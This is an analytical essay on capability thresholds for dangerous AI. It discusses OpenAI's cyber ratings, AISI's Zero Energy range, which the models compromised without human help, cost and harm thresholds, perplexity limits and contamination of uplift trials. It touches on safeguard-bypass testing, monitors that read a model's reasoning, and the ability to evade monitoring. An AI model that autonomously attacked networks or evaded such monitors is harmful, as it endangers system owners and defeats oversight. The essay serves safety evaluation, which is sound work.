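A cumulative limit addresses small increases in risk that add up across releases. The *International AI Safety Report* says that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they compare marginal risks. If that level were a 15% chance of success, the fifth release in the example would exceed it, at 15.3%, although it added only 3 points. The limit has to cover the whole industry, because if each of the five companies were allowed to double the attacker's chances, all of them could comply while the success rate reached 47%.

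A cumulative limit is much less useful once someone has broken it. If attackers already have a 15.3% chance of success with an unprotected model, withholding the sixth release prevents a further increase but doesn't bring the rate back down. It also restricts the sixth developer for an increase that earlier developers caused. Applying the limit requires measuring the total, either as an increase since a starting year or as an absolute rate. Supporters of a current-tools baseline who accept a cumulative limit therefore accept that they need a second comparison.

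Another reply is to count a model as "available" only if it lacks adequate safeguards. If all ten developers in the example had protected their models effectively, attackers would still have a 5% chance. The tenth developer would then have to compare its model's 47% with that 5%, and could not use its competitors' models or its own previous one as the baseline. Even if the best unprotected model gives attackers a 10% chance, a developer whose model would give them 30% still has to account for the other 20 points.

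It offers no protection against a series of unprotected releases. Open weights make this worse because, as Kapoor and colleagues emphasise, nobody can withdraw downloaded copies. "Adequate" is also hard to define. A skilled attacker may get around safeguards that stop a novice, so the same model can be available to one but not the other, and a single baseline won't describe both.

Developers could also report uplift over the tools of a fixed starting year alongside uplift over current tools. The tenth developer would then report a 1.25-fold uplift over current tools and a ninefold uplift over the starting year's tools. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want studies to state their baselines explicitly and match them to the decision being made, and reporting both figures would do that for two different decisions. It would also make the gradual rise visible, but wouldn't stop a developer from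 reporting the ninefold figure and releasing the model anyway.

The easiest way to get the fixed-year figure is to multiply the results of successive studies, but small errors accumulate just as small risks do. If ten studies each measured a 1.25-fold uplift as 1.15-fold, multiplying them would give about a fourfold uplift, less than half the true rise.

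## The case for thresholds without a human comparison

After ten releases in the example above, 47% of attackers succeed. A developer can describe that as a ninefold uplift since the starting year or as a 1.25-fold uplift over the previous model, but the harm to victims is the same. An absolute threshold is based on the outcome itself. A developer might promise strong safeguards for any model with which more than 15% of attackers would succeed, or for any model that can carry out a specified attack alone, regardless of what people could do in 2021 or what competitors have released since.

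The argument for setting thresholds without a human comparison is that harm depends on what someone can do, not on how else they could have done it. Limits on lead in drinking water work the same way. A town isn't allowed to exceed the limit just because the next town's water is worse or its own was worse ten years ago.

Thresholds without a human comparison also have practical advantages. They don't require a control group that AI use could contaminate, or a reconstruction of how people worked in 2021. A developer can repeat the test on each new model within days. Some dangers also involve no person to compare with the model, because it acts alone.

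Developers could define an absolute threshold by a task the model completes alone, the money or time an attack takes, an estimate of expected harm, or a score on a general measure of ability.

### A task the model completes alone

OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds are the clearest example in use. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts a model as High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by running whole attacks automatically against "reasonably hardened targets", or by finding and exploiting, also automatically, vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

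A model is Critical if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human involvement. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it needs only a broad goal to plan and carry out a complete attack on a hardened target using "novel strategies".

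Neither threshold mentions an expert, a novice or a year, although the biology threshold in the same table has a 2021 baseline. The words "existing" and "novel" still involve some comparison, because they depend on what attackers could already do. But a tester can apply most of the wording by giving the model a target and seeing whether it can break in.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra met the Critical threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

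"Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has reached", but OpenAI acted on it. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors to read its written reasoning and interrupt risky actions. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it is unclear from the announcement whether OpenAI had specified them.

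According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, OpenAI unveiled the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, the first model to receive a Critical rating, and delayed public access because of that rating. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

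Outside tests show how much judgement the rating still required. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a set of challenges on real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. On this evidence, a rater could have rated Astra High by taking "hardened" to mean Elite, or Critical by taking it to mean Hard.

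### The Zero Energy network

Stronger evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. AISI builds simulated computer networks (cyber ranges) for models to attack from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, gives the results for the hardest one, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

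Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the simulation with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A run counted as a success if the model compromised the network without human help. The model did not have to evade a security team, keep its access or cause damage.

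GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thought the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 74% to 100%. At the median price of $168 a run, the twelve runs cost roughly $2,000 in model usage. An uplift trial that could reliably detect a rise from 20% to 25% would need more than two thousand people. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they show how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy but are much weaker evidence of how it would do on other networks.

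Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limitations AISI acknowledged. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to navigate. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so although they had no login details, they in effect started as attackers with a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

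AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with these models. That was the right choice for a capability threshold, which is meant to help determine whether a model needs safeguards. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than the range required.

AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating, which OpenAI had by then also given to both GPT-6.2 models. The evidence is good for the novel-attack part of the threshold, since AISI had planted no route and saw the models develop and test their own ideas. It is weaker on whether the target was "hardened", because the models had a head start and faced no defenders. A test on one simulated network can't show that a model could break into "many" real critical systems, though OpenAI's wording requires only one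 of the two abilities.

### The price of an attack

Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so their success rates can't show which is more dangerous. But the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. A cost threshold would require safeguards once a model could carry out a specified attack for less than a stated sum.

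The cost of a success has to include failed attempts. If each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of one success is *c / p*. A model that costs $50 a run and succeeds one time in ten costs $500 per success on average, but a developer who counted only the successful runs would report $50.

Cost limits how many attacks someone can afford. A budget of $100,000 would pay for about 230 successful runs at GPT-6 Astra's median price and nearly 600 at GPT-6.2 Astra's. OpenAI already considers cost in its "net new" test but sets no dollar figure in its cyber thresholds.

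A threshold set as a sum of money would be awkward to defend. Companies set the price of using their models, so halving that price would halve the measured cost of an attack without changing what the model can do. The measured cost also leaves out the attacker's own labour and equipment. News coverage tends to feature the best run, which for GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median cost. Some coverage of Zero Energy compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range, but Thesis9 points out that the people were building the network that the model broke into.

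The choice of sum also depends on human performance. A price of $168 is worrying mainly because a skilled human team would presumably charge far more, and checking that requires comparing agents with people, as RAND has done.

### An estimate of expected harm

A threshold could instead limit the harm that analysts expect from a model. They begin with a threat model, an account of who might attack, how, and with what result. A simple version multiplies four estimates:

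expected harm per year = *A × p × u × H*

Here *A* is the number of attempts per year, *p* is the share that succeed when attackers have the model, *u* is the share of those successes that lead to severe harm, and *H* is the average harm in those cases. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a weapon, 15% succeed, one success in ten leads to an attack, and an attack kills 2,000 people on average. The expected harm is 10 × 0.15 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 300 deaths a year.

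An estimate of deaths is closer to what people care about than any test score. It also puts models and safeguards on the same scale. If safeguards stopped nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, an estimate of 300 deaths would fall to 30, and a regulator could compare both figures with a limit.

The problem is that errors in the four estimates compound. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the combined error would be about a factor of nine (3 raised to the square root of 4). The answer would lie anywhere from about 33 to 2,700 deaths. If all four errors went the same way, it could be as low as 4 or as high as 24,300. Two honest analysts could easily disagree about whether such a model exceeded a limit of 500.

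Evaluations can narrow only one of the four estimates, *p*. Measuring it takes a group of people with the model but no control group, so contamination can't distort the result. But without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the harm the model causes. If 12% of the groups would have succeeded anyway, 240 of the 300 deaths would happen without the model. The total is enough to judge how dangerous the situation is, but withholding the model could prevent only the other 60 deaths.

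OpenAI uses threat models to choose its capability thresholds, and considers safeguards when it assesses the likelihood of severe harm. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But it doesn't set a maximum probability for that harm. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the people making the decision have to judge what probability is acceptable.

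### Perplexity, a general measure of ability

The other absolute thresholds all require someone to pick a danger in advance. A threshold on a general measure avoids this by limiting how capable a model may be overall. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of *N* tokens,

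perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

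OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in ability.

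The idea has a regulatory precedent. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier (2025)* explains that pretraining suited regulators because it needed scarce computing power that they could track, and because the amount used roughly predicted what a model could do. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining rather than the computing power used, so a company can't avoid a limit on it by training more efficiently.

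In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen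 to a company that broke the limit.

Altman and Brockman's proposal relies partly on a human comparison. Perplexity doesn't involve one, but the limit they want is relative to people, and they offer no way to convert between the two. Their allowance for growing human abilities also raises the same problem as uplift studies. If a person working with AI counts as a person, human ability rises with every good AI release, and the limit could rise with it.

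Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Companies can also change the measured loss by changing how they train or test. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

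Kaplan's figures support the first drawback. They set loss beside the combined benchmark score that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains, the index uses a statistical method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that two models can be compared even if they took different tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists these values for OpenAI's models:

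| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, while the index rose by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive Claude Sonnet versions also had nearly the same loss, though their scores rose from 130 to 140. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall quickly. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all the progress made in those three years.

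Pachocki had conceded this point and three others: companies' scores are hard to compare, nobody knows how low loss can go, and a loss value doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability. The last is the most serious for dangerous capability evaluations, because a developer can't tell from a loss of 0.76 whether a model can break into a hardened network.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could game the measure. For example, a developer could build a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so one such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, however capable it was. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep finding better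 training methods while the limit held, and then advance very quickly once it was lifted.

They still favour a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. They expect it to slow development, and think companies could add rules for later training once a standard exists. They also think an outside body could easily create a shared test text, which would make companies comparable. This defence supports perplexity limits as a way to slow AI development in general, but not as a substitute for testing dangerous abilities. Kaplan's proposal is better suited to that purpose because it would track several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

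In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) rejects the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. A threshold can still work if Brock is right, because it requires only a number that rises reliably with danger. But the case of GPT-4.5 and o3 suggests that perplexity doesn't meet even this lower standard.

### Where people come back in

A threshold without a human comparison still depends on human judgement. Experts choose the task and the pass mark, as someone had to in Anthropic's virology trial. AISI grades the difficulty of its shorter cyber tasks by human skill level, from non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert.

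Supporters can reply that an uplift study needs the same choices, plus a control group. Developers can also publish a task and pass mark before they test a model, which gives outsiders time to object. This is a good reply, but experts may still misjudge which tasks are hard for a model. In Irregular's tests, both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. That may be chance, or the labels may not match how difficult the challenges are for models.

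The meaning of "reasonably hardened" will also change. As defenders use AI to find and repair flaws, ordinary networks should become harder to attack, and a network that was well defended in 2026 may seem poorly defended in 2029. Zero Energy would become a fixed-year baseline if AISI kept it unchanged, with the defences fixed instead of the people. Constant updates would make it a current-tools baseline, and a model could then fall below the threshold without getting weaker.

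The second result makes sense because a model that can no longer break into anything important is less dangerous. A threshold based on harm should therefore take better defences into account. Testers could keep a dated version of each network to track progress and build a new one to judge present danger. But many organisations are slow to improve their defences, and a test based on the best-protected networks would not measure the danger to the rest.

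Fixed tests also become too easy quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations. AISI had expected the Zero Energy test to last much longer, but models solved it the first time they tried.

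This matters less for a threshold than for a measure of progress. Once a model has shown a dangerous ability, nobody needs the test to rank its successors, and cost can still rank them if necessary. The problem arises earlier, when models have passed all the easy tests and no hard one exists yet. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Developers then "cannot rule out" danger, which was OpenAI's position with Astra in August. A developer who waits for proof at that stage may not get it until after the release, so OpenAI was right to treat its uncertainty as a reason for caution.

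The hardest objection to answer is that a model's performance by itself doesn't show what a person can do with it. A skilled attacker might succeed with a model that fails on its own, for example by correcting its mistakes or giving it better tools. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI didn't test what an expert could have done with it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because the danger comes from the model together with its tools and the software that runs it. Booz Allen sells cyber services, but AISI also regards its own results as a lower bound. A solo test is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

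A person using a model might also achieve less than the model does alone. In cyberattacks this gap can be small. If a model needs only a high-level goal and has no effective safeguards, its success alone is close to a direct measure of what a novice could do with it. In biology, however, a person usually has to do the physical work. A beginner may fail at an experiment even if the model plans it perfectly, and no test of the model alone would reveal that. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns what novices can do with the model's help, so testing it still requires a study of people.

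## Whether a control group without AI can still be formed

Testing a model against a fixed-year baseline requires people who will work without AI, and researchers can still find them. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for AISI that, between September 2025 and January 2026, assigned about half of its 157 participants to control groups without AI. It is less clear that such a group performs the way people did before chatbots.

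### What counts as working without AI

The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described control groups with very different tools. Some studies allow only internet search or software without AI, while others provide human experts or alternative software. A control group always has some technology, and opinions about what counts as AI change. One interviewee gave the example that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

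Internet search now raises the same difficulty. McCaslin and colleagues warned in 2025 that parts of the internet already looked fairly different from how they looked in 2023, because search engines had built in AI and people were using it to write web pages. A control participant can therefore read a model's answer without opening a chatbot. McCaslin and colleagues suggest keeping the control group away from certain search engines and websites. That deals with AI summaries in search results, but not with AI-written web pages, which nobody can reliably identify.

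An archive of pages saved in 2021 would solve this. It would also match the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biology threshold better than today's internet with chatbots blocked would, since it would leave out every method published after that year. But someone would have to build the archive and make it as easy to search as the real internet was, or the control group would do worse than people did in 2021.

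Participants may also break the rules. McCaslin and colleagues mention control participants who use a chatbot "after hours" to help with the task, and participants who know each other and share what they have learned. Paskov and colleagues call this sharing "spillover", and it can affect a control group even if no one in the group uses a chatbot. Cheating seems common when participants are unsupervised. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that participants in online studies admit to routinely using language models for tasks meant to measure human responses.

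McCaslin and colleagues want trials to pay extra for reaching milestones, because the attackers of concern are often persistent and highly motivated. But the bonus also gives control participants a reason to cheat by asking a chatbot at home. Paskov and colleagues note that people with little at stake are less likely to cheat but also less like attackers.

### How secret AI use shrinks the result

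Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 40% succeed with it. If 30% of the control group secretly use AI and do as well as the people who have it openly, the control group's success rate is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%.

The measured uplift falls from 30 points to 21, and the ratio from 4 to about 2.1. In general, if the true success rates are *p₁* with AI and *p₀* without it, and a share *c* of the control group secretly uses AI,

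measured difference = *p₁* − [(1 − *c*)*p₀* + *c p₁*] = (1 − *c*)(*p₁* − *p₀*).

If a fraction *c* of the control group cheats by using AI, and the cheaters do as well as the AI group, the expected difference in success rates between the groups shrinks by that fraction. The ratio of the success rates can shrink far more, because it can't exceed 1/*c*. With 30% of controls cheating, the expected ratio is at most about 3.3, even for a task that nobody could do without AI.

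Cheating in the control group can hide one proposed warning sign. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) would treat an infinite ratio, where some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. If 5 of 100 controls secretly use AI, and 40% of people who use it succeed, the control group has two successes. The ratio is then 20 instead of infinite, so the result doesn't trigger the flag.

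Dividing the measured difference by (1 − *c*) reverses the shrinkage, giving 21 / 0.7 = 30. This is the complier-average causal effect, the effect among people who would follow the rules of either group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it as a secondary check. The main analysis should compare the groups as they were assigned, including participants who broke the rules, because any other comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

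The correction requires knowing *c*, the share of the control group that cheats, and people hide cheating. If only a third of the cheaters admit it, *c* appears to be 0.1 and the corrected uplift is 23 points instead of 30. The correction also assumes that the cheaters' AI is as good as the model under test. If they use a weaker public chatbot, with which only 25% succeed, the control group scores 14.5%, the measured difference is 25.5 points, and dividing by 0.7 gives 36, which is too high. Even when the corrected uplift is accurate, it applies only to participants who followed the rules. It equals the average for everyone only if the cheaters would have gained just as much from AI.

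The correction does not restore the lost precision. With 200 people in each group, a clean trial would measure the 30-point uplift to within about 8 points either way. The contaminated trial measures 21 points to within about 9, and the division that raises the estimate to 30 points also widens the margin to 12.

None of this helps when AI reaches the whole control group through ordinary web pages. Suppose AI-written guides and search summaries raise everyone's success rate without a chatbot from 10% to 16%. The measured uplift is then 24 points. Nobody has cheated, so *c* is 0 and the correction changes nothing. Counting everyone as exposed would make *c* equal to 1, and the formula would divide by zero, because the trial has no unexposed people from whom to estimate the original rate. The 24-point result is correct for a current-tools baseline, since people now succeed 16% of the time without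 a chatbot, but it is wrong for a 2021 baseline, and no analysis of the trial's own data can fix that error.

### People who refuse to work without AI

A trial can also lose participants before it starts. METR (2026) had this problem when studying how AI affects programmers' speed. In its first study, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second study that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

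By then more developers were using agents, AI tools that can carry out whole programming tasks. A growing share told METR they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held some tasks back from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

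The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the missing people and tasks are those AI helps most. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers hold back those tasks, the average for the rest will understate the speed-up.

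Random assignment can't correct for heavy AI users declining to take part, since it only balances the people who enroll. Suppose 60 of every 100 eligible people rely on AI and would gain 40 points from it, while the rest would gain 15. The average gain would be 30 points. If half of the heavy users decline, the average among those left is about 26. People who drop out after learning that they can't use AI cause a bigger problem, because they leave only the control group, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

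METR's experience doesn't fully apply to dangerous capability evaluations. An uplift study usually sets the tasks, so participants can't withhold any. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some developers away. A well-paid trial that takes a day should lose fewer people than one that disrupts their ordinary work for months. The problem is likely to be worst for experts, whose time is expensive and who may have built their working habits around AI.

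Researchers could instead look for people who already work without AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes one such group, the 958 human-only teams in a hacking competition. But people who choose to compete without AI may differ from those who use it.

### Whether losing AI makes people worse

A habitual AI user who has to work without it in the control group may do worse than someone who never used AI. That would inflate the measured uplift, whereas control participants who use AI despite the rules shrink it.

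Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether short-term AI use makes people worse at working without it. In their first experiment, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with an assistant based on GPT-5, while others solved them unaided. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped more of them than those who had never had it, who solved 74%.

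Part of that gap may have come from how Liu and colleagues screened participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the unaided group but not from the AI group, where the assistant could supply the answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, they screened everyone before introducing the assistant. The gap narrowed, with the AI group scoring 71% and the control group 77%. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused the lower scores.

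These experiments provide little evidence about habitual use. They tested the effect of 10 to 15 minutes of help, and participants could give up without losing pay. In an uplift study, the control group works without an assistant from the start instead of losing one halfway through, and its members may be offered a bonus.

Medicine offers closer evidence, but very little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured doctors' unassisted performance after they had started using AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients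 could explain some or all of the drop.

Other experiments found weaker effects or none. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game better with AI's help. When they later played without it, they held 0.25 more discs per game than people who had never had help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people solving logic puzzles improved by 1.95 correct answers a minute without AI and by 1.32 with cheap access to it, but the statistical evidence for a real difference was weak.

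Contamination seems to distort the difference between the groups' success rates more than loss of skill does. If the Polish doctors' relative fall of 21% applied to the control group in the example, its success rate would drop from 10% to 7.9%. Uplift would rise from 30 percentage points to 32, whereas cheating by 30% of the control group would lower it to 21. Loss of skill would affect the ratio more, raising it from 4 to about 5.1. These figures are a rough guess because they apply a result from colonoscopy to other tasks, and years of reliance on AI could do more harm than three months.

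People's skill with AI keeps growing too, so the group with the model would probably do better in a later trial. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. That later skill matters more for safety, and a trial that recruits people with little AI experience will probably underestimate it.

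### Keeping AI out of the control group

Locked-down computers and network blocks can stop most cheating during working hours. A laboratory trial used both, and only 4 of 76 control participants later admitted to occasional AI use (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Researchers can also record participants' screens, or schedule the groups at different times so that they don't meet.

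These measures end when participants go home. A supervised session of a few hours can keep a control group almost entirely free of AI use, so a no-AI group is still quite feasible for a short written task. A project lasting weeks can't guarantee this. Paskov and colleagues point out that realism and control therefore conflict, since attackers also work for weeks. Researchers running long projects should expect some contamination and plan to measure it.

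One way to estimate *c* is to offer an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to using AI without penalty. The offer will be more convincing if the researchers have already paid the bonuses. The confessions still give only a minimum for *c*, so it makes sense to repeat the correction with higher values.

Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested removing people who broke the rules, but this can introduce a new bias. If the 30% who cheat would all have failed without AI, the remaining 70% include everyone who could succeed unaided, and their success rate is 14%, not 10%. Removing the cheaters would then give an estimated uplift of 26 points, which is closer to the truth than 21 but still too low.

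Experts' loss of skill at working without AI is harder to remedy than differences in their skill at using it. Researchers could give the control group a few weeks of practice without AI before the trial, but nobody knows how much skill that would restore. To handle differences in skill with AI, researchers can measure that skill before assigning people to groups, balance the groups accordingly, and train everyone to use AI. McCaslin and colleagues prefer to train both groups, because training only the people who will have the model might also teach them something about the task.

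### Adding a third group

A trial with three groups separates a new model's contribution from that of public AI. Suppose the success rates are 10% without AI, 30% with public AI, and 40% with both public AI and the new model. The new model adds 10 percentage points to what public AI provides, which can inform a decision about release. The same trial can be used for a threshold based on a fixed year, because it also measures the 30-point gain over no AI, but only to the extent that the no-AI group resembles people in that year.

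The third group also makes contamination easier to handle. Researchers don't have to keep the two AI groups off public chatbots, and controls can't get an unreleased model at home. If 30% of the no-AI group cheat with public chatbots, that group scores 16%, which is 14 points behind the public-AI group. Dividing 14 by 0.7, the share who didn't cheat, gives the true gap of 20 points. Adding the new-model group's 10-point lead over the public-AI group gives the correct total of 30. Researchers no longer have to assume that the cheaters' AI is as good as the new model, because the public-AI group shows how much public chatbots help.

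The cost is in the number of participants. For a task that people either pass or fail, the standard formula for the size of each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* and *q* are the two success rates. The value of *z*₁ depends on how often researchers will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80%. The first factor is then about 7.85, so comparing 10% with 40% takes

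7.85 × (0.09 + 0.24) / 0.3² ≈ 29 people per group,

while comparing 30% with 40% takes

7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.1² ≈ 353.

Most of the increase comes from the squared difference in the formula's denominator, which means a gap one third as large needs nine times as many people. Contamination also increases the required sample size by narrowing the gap. If cheating raises the control group's success rate from 10% to 19%, the trial needs about 70 people per group instead of 29. With only 29 per group, it would have about a 44% chance of detecting the difference.

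Three groups of 353 would take about 1,060 people, but the group working without AI, which is the hardest to recruit, can be much smaller. With 50 people in that group and 353 in each AI group, the trial would need 756 people and would still measure the total uplift to within about 10 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95% power because, like OpenAI in 2024, they worry more about missing a real danger than about a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is more concerned about false positives, which could set bad precedents in a young field, and asks for a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims. The formula gives these numbers per group:

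| False-alarm rate | Power | 10% against 40% | 30% against 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 29 | 353 |
| 5% | 95% | 48 | 585 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 49 | 599 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 73 | 892 |

The two proposals guard against opposite mistakes and require almost the same resources. For a decision about safeguards, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, since a developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard later but can't undo an attack. They also want developers who claim that a model adds little to prove this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within preset limits. If a new model truly added nothing to a 30% success rate, a study would need about 360 people per group to have 80% power to show that the difference was under 10 percentage points in either direction.

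Real trials have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial of 30 experts in three groups, which found no significant uplift. With ten people per group, a trial of a pass-or-fail task would have less than a 40% chance of detecting even a rise in the success rate from 10% to 40%.

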